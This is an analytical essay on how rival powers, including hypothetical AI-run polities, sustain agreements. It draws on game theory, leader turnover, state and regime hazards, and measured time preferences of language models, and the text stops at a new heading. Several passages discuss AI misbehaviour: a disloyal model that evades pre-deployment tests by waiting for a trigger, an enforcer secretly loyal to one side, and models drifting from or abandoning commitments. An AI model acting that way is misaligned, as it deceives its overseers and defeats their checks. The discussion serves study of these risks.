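When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, Bill Clinton said that he had no quarrel with the Serbian people, only with their leaders. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith work out what would follow if states really did punish leaders rather than countries. In their version of grim trigger, if a leader violates the agreement, the other state refuses to cooperate for as long as that leader holds office, then starts afresh with any successor.

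A's citizens then have a reason to remove the violator. Removal may take little more than a vote, or it may take a civil war, but it regains them R − P points a year. It is worthwhile if they lose no more than (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) points in the process. With the usual payoffs and yearly periods, citizens who discount at 5% would accept losing up to 39 points, while citizens who discount at 25% would accept losing only about 7. Patient citizens therefore make their leader easier to deter, even if the leader is impatient.

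A leader whom the citizens would remove gains T − R by violating and loses the benefits of office from then on. If these are worth Z points a year, restraint pays when

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + Z).**

In McGillivray and Smith's example, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.09 when office is worth 10 points. With the payoffs used here, it falls to 0.17. The threshold falls below 0.5 only if leaders value office more than the difference between mutual restraint and mutual taking, and the citizens of both countries can remove their leaders easily enough.

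The formula assumes that a leader who complies will keep office indefinitely. If the leader instead has only a chance s of keeping office each year, s times δ must reach 0.17, which is impossible when s is below about one in six. A leader who is certain to lose the next election therefore has no future in office to protect by complying.

The arrangement is also weak when a country loses less by removing its leader than the 2 points it gains from a violation. The country then does best by letting its leader cheat and dismissing the leader afterwards, and only the leader's wish to stay in office prevents this. McGillivray and Smith pointed out that other countries would no longer trust the arrangement if citizens could promise to compensate a dismissed leader.

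Leader-specific punishment is also gentler when monitoring is poor. McGillivray and Smith (2005) examined this case in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*. Under ordinary grim trigger, one false alarm ends restraint for good. If the punishment lasts only while the leader is in office, a country that can hold elections recovers quickly from a false alarm, while a dictatorship may have to wait until its leader dies.

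After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut their economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although Jordan's policies had barely changed. This single case proves little, since the Gulf states may have wanted to keep a new and inexperienced king from falling.

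### What happens when leaders change

McGillivray and Smith explained why their theory is hard to test directly. If leaders fear dismissal for breaking agreements, they will seldom break them, so there will be few dismissals to study. Researchers have instead looked at whether relations between countries change when their leaders do.

McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that new leaders disturb trade, particularly in autocracies. After its leader changes, a country is also more likely both to file and to face complaints at the World Trade Organization, and the effect is much larger outside democracies. Anti-dumping cases, in which firms seek protection from underpriced imports, start at about twice the normal rate after an autocracy changes leaders, but there is no clear increase after a democracy does.

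New leaders also tend to end wars and trade disputes that their predecessors had continued. A change of leader removes some old grievances, but it also lets the new government raise complaints that the last one ignored, and rivals may test the new leader's resolve with provocations.

Who supports a leader seems to matter as much as who the leader is. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, collected data on cases in which a new leader came to power with the backing of different domestic interests, and examined whether states kept their military alliances. Such changes made states more likely to abandon an alliance, chiefly in non-democracies. An autocrat's chosen heir is thus a safer partner than a usurper, which fits the idea that a party or ruling group can inherit a relationship.

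The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of cooperation between states. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) expected governments to order fewer weapons from their existing suppliers after a change of leader, because the suppliers would be unsure what the new leader wanted. Mehrl found no consistent effect in global records of leadership changes and major weapons orders from 1950 to 2022, even in autocracies dominated by one person or after a change of ruling coalition. Mehrl suggests that suppliers may keep selling because weapons give them influence over the buyer. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, Russia and China were among the countries that kept supplying its armed forces, but several earlier suppliers, including Israel and South Korea, no longer appeared in the records.

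### Democracies and different kinds of autocracy

The evidence on alliances suggests that long tenure does not make leaders more reliable. Autocratic leaders usually stay in office longer than democratic ones, yet Gaubatz (1996) found that military alliances between democracies outlasted both those between autocracies and those between a democracy and an autocracy. Ashley Leeds argued in 1999 that democratic leaders can make more credible promises because breaking them damages them politically, and her statistical tests found more cooperation between democracies than between other pairs of states. Edward Mansfield and colleagues found in 2002 that democracies were also more likely to form preferential trade agreements.

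It is harder to assess whether states comply with agreements than whether they sign them or how long the agreements last. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that democracies were less likely than other states to comply with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which restricts controls on current international payments. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies were less reliable allies when war came. These findings can be compatible with Gaubatz's, since an alliance may last for decades without anybody calling on it. But they weaken the case that democracies are better at resisting the temptation to break agreements, which is what the repeated-game argument is about.

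In a 2014 study using data on international events between 1990 and 2004, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personal dictatorships. They reasoned that some autocrats face constraints like those on elected leaders. In a single-party state, senior officials may be able to replace the leader, and changing policy may require their agreement, whereas a personal dictator can reverse policy overnight. The finding supports the importance of accountability, but single-party regimes also tend to last longer, so their patience could explain it equally well.

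### Why patience is hard to isolate

Researchers can observe how long a leader stayed in power but not how long the leader expected to stay, and the two can be very different. King Hussein ruled Jordan for 46 years, but he survived repeated assassination attempts and may never have felt sure of another ten years.

Term limits come closer to measuring how long leaders expect to stay in office, because the end date is public. But some leaders expect to change the rules, as Xi Jinping may have before China abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. A limit that does hold shortens a leader's future in office and ends voters' power to punish the leader at the same time. In the theory of Conconi and colleagues, the extra conflict comes entirely from the lost power to punish, but a leader who stopped caring about the future would produce the same figures.

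Secure leaders also differ from insecure ones in ways unrelated to how long they expect to rule. A government with large oil revenues can buy off its opponents at home, and it may need its neighbours' land less. Statistical controls help only with the differences that researchers have measured.

Cooperation may itself keep leaders in office. Suppose some leaders keep the peace and have a 5% chance each year of losing power, while others fight and have a 10% chance. The peaceful leaders will last 20 years on average and the others 10. Tenure and peace will then be correlated even if no leader considers the future.

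Flores (2012), in *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change*, addressed a related problem in studies of whether new leaders end wars. A war that is going badly may bring down a leader and also be close to its end, so the change of leader may look like the cause of the peace. Flores modelled the timing of both events together and found that the effect of a new leader depended on the country's institutions and the stage of the war.

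The same institutions can make a regime both durable and restrained, which makes it hard to tell whether durability itself leads to restraint. A ruling party strong enough to outlive its founder may also be strong enough to stop the next leader from breaking a treaty. The regime's restraint would then come from internal rules rather than from concern for the distant future. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare many otherwise similar regimes, including long-lived ones with unconstrained rulers and short-lived ones with tightly constrained rulers.

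The answer also depends on which form of cooperation researchers count. Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* models politicians who want future governments to protect the environment but are tempted to raise consumption while they hold office. A treaty lets them bind their successors. In the model, treaties attract more signatories than they would if politicians' preferences were consistent over time, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. Leaders who expect to lose power may therefore sign more treaties, while patient powers, as Fearon argued, may hold out longer for better terms, so counting signatures could make impatient governments look more cooperative.

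### Horizons outside the sample

Even a perfect study of past leaders would cover only a narrow range of patience. If leaders discount the future at 5% a year, care only about their time in office and face a 5% to 40% yearly risk of losing it, their effective discount rates run from 10% to 45%. With the usual payoffs, all of them would keep an agreement if the response lag were one year, and none would if it were ten. Differences in tenure would affect the outcome only for lags between about one and a half and seven years. A weak link between tenure and cooperation could therefore mean only that most agreements had lags outside this range.

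A power that discounts at 0.1% a year is far more patient than any in these records, but the model of Conconi and colleagues allows a conditional estimate of how it would behave. If each period is a four-year term, the threshold discount factor of 0.67 for a leader whom nobody can dismiss corresponds to a discount rate of about 10% a year. An autocrat who discounts at 15% would therefore attack, while one who discounts at 0.1% would keep the peace even without elections. The poor record of human autocrats is thus weak evidence about a permanent and very patient ruler, provided that, as the model also assumes, no attack can win everything for good.

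The better-supported finding, that accountable leaders are easier to restrain, may not carry over to an AI-run polity either. Leader-specific punishment works on leaders who want to stay in office. If an AI system that was indifferent to being replaced made the polity's decisions, or if many copies made them with no single leader, other powers would have to punish the polity as a whole. Restraint would then depend on whether the polity itself was patient enough to meet the ordinary threshold.

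## How patient would an AI-run polity be?

A power's effective discount rate includes both its pure time preference and the dangers it faces. A government with no impatience at all may therefore still break an agreement if it expects to fall within ten years. Computer programs do not grow old, but an AI-run polity would discount the future very little only if it also faced little danger of destruction, replacement or a change in its goals.

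### Adding up the hazards

Suppose a power has a pure time preference of r. Let h₁ be the yearly hazard that something destroys it, h₂ the hazard that a new government or governing model replaces the old one and drops its commitments, and h₃ the hazard that its goals drift until it no longer values the agreement. If these hazards are independent, a payoff due in t years that depends on avoiding all of them is worth

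e^(−rt) × e^(−h₁t) × e^(−h₂t) × e^(−h₃t) = e^(−(r + h₁ + h₂ + h₃)t).

The effective rate is therefore the simple sum of the four.

The sum should also include a partner's hazards. If B collapses, or new rulers in B tear up the agreement, A loses the benefits of restraint just as it would if A itself had collapsed. Two powers that each face a 2% hazard therefore have a combined hazard of about 4%. For ten such powers, the combined hazard is about 20% if losing any one of them ends the agreement for all.

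The next table gives the longest response lag that still deters a power with a pure time preference of only 0.1%, using the usual payoffs and a 2% hazard for each power.

| Hazards included | Effective rate | Longest lag, T = 5 | Longest lag, T = 21 | Longest lag, T = 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 693 years | 105 years | 10 years |
| A's own | 2.1% | 33 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| A's and B's | 4.1% | 17 years | 2.6 years | 3 months |
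| All ten powers' | 20.1% | 3.4 years | 6 months | 18 days |

In the third row, making A perfectly patient would lower its effective rate only from 4.1% to 4%. Making the two governments more durable would lower it far more. A larger group could also agree in advance to carry on if it lost a member, which would avoid most of the increase in the last row.

### Dangers that depend on what a power did

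A hazard adds to a power's discount rate only if it strikes regardless of whether the power keeps the agreement. Suppose A discounts the future at 5% a year, and gets 3 points a year while restraint lasts and 1 point a year after it breaks down. Lasting restraint is then worth 60 points and breakdown 20, so A has 40 points to lose. If A also faces a 5% yearly chance of being destroyed whatever it does, both values halve and it has only 20 points to lose.

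Now suppose the 5% danger comes from rivals that attack only violators. Complying is still worth 60 points, but continuing as a violator is worth only 10, so A has 50 points to lose and the same danger now strengthens restraint.

Citizens who remove a leader for breaking a treaty create this helpful kind of danger. A treaty between AI-run polities could likewise require a violator to replace its governing model. This might deter even a model that was indifferent to its own survival, if it cared about its goals and expected its replacement to abandon them.

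Other dangers shrink when a power breaks mutual restraint, so they encourage it to strike first. One is the danger in the earlier example, where a power feared its rival would make a winning bid.

### How long human powers last

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 died, 50 of them violently. If about 75 states existed in a typical year, a state's chance of dying was roughly 0.5% a year, although violent deaths became rare after 1945.

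Regimes are more fragile than states. Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships 15 and single-party regimes 23. Leaders are replaced even more often. For example, 17 American presidents left office during the twentieth century.

| What ends | Average life | Approximate yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A state | 200 years | 0.5% |
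| A single-party regime | 23 years | 4% |
| A personal dictatorship | 15 years | 7% |
| A military regime | 9 years | 11% |
| An American presidency | 6 years | 17% |

The row that applies to an agreement depends on whether successors keep it. If every new government honours it, the state's hazard of 0.5% applies, and two such states face a combined hazard of 1%. If every president decides afresh and cares only about the time in office, the hazard is 17%. An AI-run polity would also need a reliable way to pass on its commitments, even if its computers never failed.

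### The case for very low rates

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. An institution with an expected life of a million years has a 0.0001% chance of ending each year, 1/5,000 of the chance for human states.

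Their argument begins with storage. A computer can keep several copies of the same data and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001%. The same method protects calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

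Keeping copies in many places would also protect against local accidents, so only a worldwide event could destroy them all. Toby Ord has put the risk that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or unrecoverable collapse this century at about 1 in 10,000. An AI civilisation might survive even such disasters. A large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption mainly threatens people by blocking sunlight and killing crops, but computers could run on nuclear power.

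Automation would also remove some common causes of political change. A reliably loyal AI system would not join a coup, as soldiers can. Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable regimes might become permanent, contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's, where each succession changed the regime despite efforts to preserve it. Ageing may matter less than one would expect, however. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Forethought, the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

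A working AI system can change as it learns, even if the original is stored perfectly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest restarting the original whenever a difficult question comes up and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could brief several copies differently and take a majority vote. It could also reset its ordinary AI workers often, and have systems with less exposure to new ideas supervise those with more.

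Voting among copies works well against random drift. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is only 0.03%. But if there is also a 2% chance that one persuasive argument changes all the copies together, voting does not reduce that risk.

The three researchers are more confident that goals can be stored than that AI systems can be kept faithful to them. They think an institution could probably remove almost all internal drift if it wanted to, but they cannot rule out every possible cause of drift.

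### Why rivals raise the hazard

The claim about millions of years concerns a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. The powers in a repeated game have rivals, so the lowest hazard estimates apply to a world where restraint between powers would be unnecessary.

Dominance helps an institution preserve its goals. Without competitors, it can use slow and expensive methods to check its AI systems, because it can stop anyone else from building better ones. If new ideas threatened its goals, it could halt research in philosophy or even in technology. A power with a rival would fall behind if it did the same. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

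Foreign enemies can also destroy a polity directly, as they did Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Forethought notes that aligned AI systems and redundant copies would protect an institution from its own supporters and from natural disasters, but its argument that the institution would survive outside attack depends on the institution being dominant. Even then, Forethought is unsure whether it would be safe from hacking, since an attack on highly centralised systems might do worldwide damage.

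Some safety measures would deliberately shorten a polity's time horizon. Formation Research wants ways to break up an undesirable permanent regime, such as adding random errors to an AI ruler's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), restarting it regularly or building it to wear out. A rival could also introduce such errors as an attack. A planned expiry date might protect a polity's own citizens, but its partners would have to consider that date when deciding how much an agreement with it was worth.

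### Can a polity learn without changing its values?

If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, error correction could preserve them while the rest of the system learned. Human values instead seem to depend on many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experiences can alter. Forethought accepts that AGI may be similar, and that its goals may also shift when the concepts used to state them change.

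The agreement to leave the resources beyond Earth alone has this problem. Suppose that, after two centuries, A learns to collect sunlight close to the Sun and send the energy home. Two powers with perfect copies of the original treaty could honestly disagree about whether that counts as taking resources. Restarting the systems that signed it might help, but somebody would have to explain the new technology, and the explanation could influence their answer.

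A long reflection raises a harder problem, because its purpose is to let people change their minds. A power whose values could never change could not take part sincerely. A power might instead fix only its commitment to the agreement and leave its other views open, much as a constitution can protect elections without deciding who wins them. But it might then conclude that waiting is wrong, for instance because every year of delay wastes energy that could have supported happy lives, and the chance of its reaching that conclusion is part of the hazard.

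### When a new model takes over

Suppose A hands its government to a newly trained model every year, and each model has a 2% chance of abandoning its predecessors' commitments. The first break comes after 50 years on average, and the agreement has a 13% chance of surviving a century. Each model might have been perfectly patient if it had stayed in charge, but A's horizon is still that of an institution expected to last 50 years. If B does the same, the chance of a break rises to about 4% a year, and the agreement lasts 25 years on average.

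More frequent updates raise the hazard. If A adopts a new model every month and each has the same 2% chance of abandoning the agreement, A's hazard alone is about 24% a year. With annual updates, A's hazard would fall to 0.1% a year only if no more than one new model in a thousand abandoned the agreement.

Today's models change noticeably from one version to the next. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decisions by language models, asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose as though the yearly interest rate were 5.4%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as though it were 11.3%. In another test, models had to balance equal pay against company revenue when assigning tasks to workers. On a scale from 0 for equality to 1 for revenue, the same two models scored 0.23 and 0.69. Google probably made no effort to keep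 these tendencies constant, so a polity that cared about continuity could keep them more stable.

One method would be to test each candidate model before giving it power. If the tests caught nine out of ten models that would abandon the agreement, a 2% hazard would fall to about 0.2%. Testing a model is much easier than vetting a human successor, because testers can put copies of the same model through thousands of simulated crises. If it passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000.

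That confidence extends only to situations like the simulated ones. Forethought points out that a disloyal model could wait for a signal its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Tools for reading a model's internal calculations might expose such a plan, though nobody knows how well they will work on future systems.

A polity could also divide power among models of different ages, like the five-member council in the discussion of human leaders. If five models govern by majority and one is replaced each year, a single disloyal newcomer cannot end the agreement. If each newcomer independently has a 2% chance of being disloyal, the chance that the agreement ends in a given year falls to about 0.005%. But one flawed training method could make several newcomers in a row disloyal, and the council would then offer much less protection.

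### Minds that run faster

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a person's experiences 1,000 years in each calendar year. If it discounts at 0.1% per experienced year, its discount rate is 100% per calendar year, compounded continuously, so a payoff due next year is worth only 37% as much as one today. With T = 5, the longest delay at which a response still deters it falls from 693 years at human speed to about eight months. At 5% per experienced year, a payoff loses half its value with every five calendar days of delay.

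AI systems that think quickly need not discount the future more steeply per calendar year. Someone who wants the forests to survive until 2100 does not want it less because they think quickly, and an AI system with goals about the outside world could also discount by calendar time. The danger is that designers might set the discount rate for one timescale and use the system on another.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes between how an AI agent discounts the future and how the company it bargains for does. The agent applies a discount factor to each round of offers, while the company discounts over real time. Because a round takes only seconds, the two rates can differ enormously. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that completed a round every ten seconds would put almost no value on a deal an hour away, even if the company would gladly wait a week.

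Faster thinking could also raise some hazards per calendar year. Forethought expects it to accelerate both technological progress and the social processes behind wars and shifts of power. If these processes sped up tenfold, a state's 0.5% annual hazard could become 5%. Drift caused by learning might also speed up, because a fast system has more time in each calendar year to come across ideas that change it. The hazard from asteroid impacts would not rise with thinking speed. Faster decisions would shorten part of the response lag, but ships would still take years to cross the solar system.

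### When nobody knows the hazard

No AI-run polity has existed, so nobody can estimate its hazards from a historical record. Suppose a power thinks its yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Its chance of surviving t years is

(e^(−0.001t) + e^(−0.05t))/2.

The power's chance of surviving ten years is about 80%, equivalent to a steady hazard of 2.3% a year. Its chance of surviving 100 years is about 46%, equivalent to a steady hazard of 0.8% a year. The equivalent hazard is lower over the longer period because a power with the high hazard would probably not last that long. If the power does survive 100 years, the chance that it had the low hazard all along is over 99%.

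For an agreement meant to last indefinitely, the optimistic possibility therefore counts for more than its even odds suggest. If the power has no pure time preference, the response lag is one year, and R and P are 3 and 1 as usual, the threat of lost restraint deters a one-year gain of up to 39 points at a 5% hazard and up to about 2,000 points at a 0.1% hazard. For a power that considers the two hazards equally likely, the limit is the average of these two figures, about 1,020 points. A steady hazard of 2.55%, the average of the two rates, would give a limit of only 77 points.

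New information could end this restraint. If violating gains 100 points, the power complies while it is unsure of its hazard, but breaks the agreement as soon as it learns that the hazard is 5%. A clear warning that a polity is unstable may therefore end restraint years before the polity falls.

### Measuring the patience of current models

Researchers have measured something like pure time preference in language models, usually by asking them to choose between money now and more money later. The results vary widely. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the models it tested discounted more steeply than people. In *EconEvals*, which included newer models, the implied interest rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4% a year. A payoff loses half its value in 18 years at the lowest rate and in 6 years at the highest.

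In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire designed for people and found that the models discounted future rewards three to eight times less steeply than humans. But people's answers to it imply that a delayed reward loses half its value in about 77 days. For the models, this would take roughly 8 to 20 months, still far less time than for the models in *EconEvals*. The two studies tested different models, but the form of the questions probably explains part of the gap.

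Financial advice is a third source of evidence. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) collected requests for advice from 1,000 American adults and simulated what would happen if people followed the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 throughout their lives. Under a standard economic model of lifetime saving, the advice implied unusually high patience. This may not reflect a preference about time, because GPT-5.2 often relied on simple rules, such as round-number savings targets and fixed withdrawals in retirement, and its advice left retired people spending too little of their savings.

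Some models show no stable time preference. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models tested did not become consistently more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between an investment paying out in six months and a larger one paying out in ten years. When the money was needed within one to five years, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year investment about half the time. Several leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

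A model may also neglect later consequences because it has not planned far enough ahead, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A single discount factor cannot distinguish this from indifference to the future. Doubt about whether a reward will arrive can also be mistaken for indifference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a payoff after a delay of t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value and the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Uncertainty about the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the reward will be lost, can produce exactly this curve if the possible rates are exponentially distributed with mean k.

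Whoever operates a model can also change its apparent patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. When *EconEvals* specified the interest rate a user wanted, all 15 models in that test followed it with at least 94% accuracy. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity and increased the likelihood of long-term answers relative to short-term ones by a factor of up to 3.4. A polity's patience might therefore depend on who could change its instructions, and its partners would need to know who that was.

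Human evidence is another reason for caution. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that measured discount rates only weakly predict what people do outside the laboratory. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents by rewarding successful actions, includes an explicit discount factor. But designers choose it for each step of a task, and it may have little to do with how a finished system would value the next century.

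These tests also leave out the hazards. A model that chooses $100 for a user faces no risk of destruction, replacement or betrayal by a partner. If two powers discounted at the rates in *EconEvals* and faced a combined 4% hazard from changes of governing model, then with T = 21 the longest lag that deters a power would be about 8 months at the highest measured rate and 16 months at the lowest. Removing that hazard would extend the 16 months to 33.

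## Would perfect memory and inspectable decisions help?

An AI-run polity could keep a complete record of what its rivals had done and let them read the programs that make its decisions. The record would probably add little, because the strategies that sustain restraint need almost no memory. Under grim trigger, a power has to remember only whether anyone has ever violated the agreement, and under tit for tat it has to remember only its rival's last move. States already remember much more. The United States and Russia kept detailed records of each other's forces under New START, and the treaty lapsed anyway.

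### What a longer memory adds

A short memory can be enough even when signals are noisy. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives an example that fits a long-lived seller whose customers each buy once. The seller gains 1 point by making a shoddy product instead of a good one, and 2 points when a customer buys the expensive version instead of the basic one. If reviews are right 90% of the time, a patient seller can average at most 1.875 points per customer in equilibrium.

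The seller can reach that figure even if customers read only the latest review, and reading all the earlier ones too could not raise the seller's average. The seller makes good and shoddy products at random, half the time each. At a discount factor of 0.95, customers always buy the expensive version after a good review and about a third of the time after a bad one.

Perfect memory also doesn't remove noise from the signals it records. Suppose an alarm about A goes off in 1% of years if A complies and 2% if it violates. After 100 years, B has a complete record of the alarms. But if A complied throughout, there is a 26% chance that the record contains two or more alarms, and if A violated every year, there is a 40% chance that it contains one or none.

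### How reputations wear away

A long record can even weaken restraint. In the 100-year agreement, calculating powers held back for decades because they suspected the other side might be stubborn. Cripps and colleagues studied how long such a reputation lasts when signals are noisy. In their model, a player may be committed to one way of acting, or may be an ordinary player that would cheat if it stood to gain. They proved that an ordinary player's rivals almost surely learn eventually that it is ordinary, unless the committed behaviour would also be an equilibrium for an ordinary player.

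Suppose B is 99% sure that A is committed to restraint, and that the alarm goes off in 1% of years if A complies and 5% if it violates. B assumes that an uncommitted A would violate every year. A single alarm lowers B's confidence only to 95%, so A risks little by violating once. The same is true the next year, but the effects add up. If A violated every year, B's confidence would typically fall to 50% after about 110 years.

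With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last forever because a single violation exposes the violator. Noisy monitoring removes that protection. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extends the result to two long-lived players, neither of whom knows exactly what the other believes, which is closer to the situation of rival powers.

The result matters less to powers patient enough to keep the agreement without a reputation. It also concerns only the long run, and a patient seller gets most of the benefit of a reputation before it fades. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown that a sufficiently patient seller who might be committed can therefore average almost 2 points per customer, above the usual limit of 1.875.

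Cripps and colleagues suggested that reputations could last if something kept renewing doubt about what kind of player each one is. Regularly changing the governing model might do this. It raises the yearly hazard, as the last section explained, but it also gives B a reason to keep taking alarms about A seriously.

Forgetting can have a similar effect. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, Ekmekci (2011) modeled customers who cannot see past reviews, only a rating that a central body chooses from a limited set after seeing all the reviews. If the seller might be committed, some rating system keeps its expected payoff close to the committed level after every history, because customers never learn enough from a coarse rating to stop caring about the next one. If customers know the seller is ordinary, hiding information brings no such benefit.

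Complete records can also make honest players too cautious. A mechanic might avoid expensive repairs that customers need, because dishonest mechanics recommend the same repairs. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in 2003 that such caution can make a market break down. *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* finds that ratings with a short memory work better than a full record or none. A power might likewise put off launching a defence against asteroids because the launch would look like a violation.

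All of these rating systems serve customers who buy once and have no records of their own. Two powers would each have their own records, and neither could easily prove that it had deleted every copy.

### Programs that read each other

Letting rivals read a polity's programs could help much more than perfect memory, because it can sustain restraint even when the powers meet only once. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. As Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) explain in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing on the player's behalf.

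Consider two programs. "Match" holds back if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise takes. "Always take" ignores the other program. With the usual payoffs, the results are:

| | B submits Match | B submits Always take |
|---|---|---|
| A submits Match | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A submits Always take | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B submits Match, A gets 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. A can never exploit B, so the arrangement works however large the temptation T is, even 201, and even for powers that care nothing about next year. It also protects an honest power from the sucker's payoff.

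Two copies of Match that differed by a single character would take from each other, which is a weakness because rival polities are unlikely to run identical software. Researchers have therefore designed more tolerant programs, including some that hold back if they can prove that the other program will too. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler one in 2019. It holds back 1% of the time regardless of the other program, and otherwise simulates that program and copies its choice. The 1% prevents two such programs from simulating each other for ever. A rival that always took would average only 1.04 points against it, compared with 3 for submitting the same program.

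Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, so there are again too many equilibria, and the powers still have to agree on which bargain to write into their code.

### Watching simulations before acting

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies AI agents that watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. After a single simulation, both agents still take, because they know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do next.

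Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, with the same arrangement repeated at each level below. Each simulation has a small chance, say 1%, of failing to start, so the chain eventually ends. The pair at the bottom chooses first. The pair above sees what they chose and then chooses, and so on up to the real pair, whose choice is the only one with consequences.

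No agent can tell whether it is real. Whenever an agent chooses, there is a 1% chance that it is real and a 99% chance that it is simulated and somebody above is watching. Suppose all the agents follow grim trigger, taking if they have seen anyone take in the simulations below. An agent that takes gains 2 points if it is real. If it is simulated, the violation spreads upwards and the real pair gets 1 point each instead of 3. The expected gain is 0.02 points and the expected loss is 1.98.

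If p is the chance that each simulation runs, restraint pays when p(R − P) ≥ (1 − p)(T − R), which rearranges to the grim-trigger threshold with p in place of δ. Kovarik and colleagues proved that, in every game, any set of strategies earns the same expected payoffs with recursive simulations as in an infinitely repeated game with a discount factor of p. Engineers could set p directly, which nobody can do with a power's patience. With T at 201, a 1% chance that a simulation fails to run is just low enough for restraint to pay, even for powers that discount the future at 50% a year.

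The match also carries over the defects of repeated games, including unfair arrangements. In one, A must let B exploit it whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to join only if they would do better than without the simulations, which would exclude the worst of these arrangements. Restraint would also unravel if the players knew of a limit on the number of simulations, as it did in the 100-year agreement.

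The most demanding assumption is that agents cannot distinguish a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a capable agent could run a randomly chosen experiment to find out. For example, an agent deciding whether to seize an asteroid might look through a telescope, so the simulation would need to show it a realistic sky.

### Handing enforcement to an AI

The online essay *Freeing Thucydides* (2026) proposes that rivals hand control of their weapons to an AI system they all trust. It credits this proposal to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and calls it speculative. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger that a declining power will attack a rising one while it still can.

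This arrangement would replace self-enforcing restraint with an enforcer. There are smaller precedents, such as the American states giving military power to a federal government that could hold them to their agreement. Rival great powers have never had an institution they trusted that much. The essay suggests that an AI system could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. It would keep its promises because of how the powers had built it, even though nobody could punish it for breaking them. Once the handover was complete, the powers' patience would no longer matter.

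According to the essay, the AI systems must be able to construct such a deal, and people must trust them. It sees several ways the first condition could fail:

- A country may already have bound itself not to bargain.
- Inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how the model will behave.
- One side could sabotage an enforcer that both sides train together.
- Every method of verification itself needs verifying.

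The essay replies that the powers need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. For example, suppose that self-enforcing restraint gives each power 3 points a year but has a 2% yearly chance of collapsing into mutual taking. An honest enforcer would make the 3 points permanent, while one secretly loyal to B would leave A with nothing. If A discounts the future at 5% a year, it gains from the handover as long as the chance of sabotage is below 19%. If A discounts at 0.1% a year, it would accept a chance of up to 63%, because it expects restraint without an enforcer to collapse early in the future it cares about.

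The essay predicts that leaders will trust the enforcer because by then they will already rely on AI systems to run their armies and economies. It also predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones. It concedes that faster technological change makes promises harder to trust, but argues that the higher stakes will push rivals to negotiate. A reader objected that higher stakes could instead make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war. The reader also asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of one side taking everything. The essay does not estimate either.

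A successful handover could also make a bad settlement permanent. The essay warns that the handover would serve whoever held power at the time, and that leaders with personally loyal AI systems could use it to dispossess everyone else. An enforcer for the long reflection would need narrow instructions, such as stopping anyone from taking resources but not interfering in the debate.

### Does the inspected program decide?

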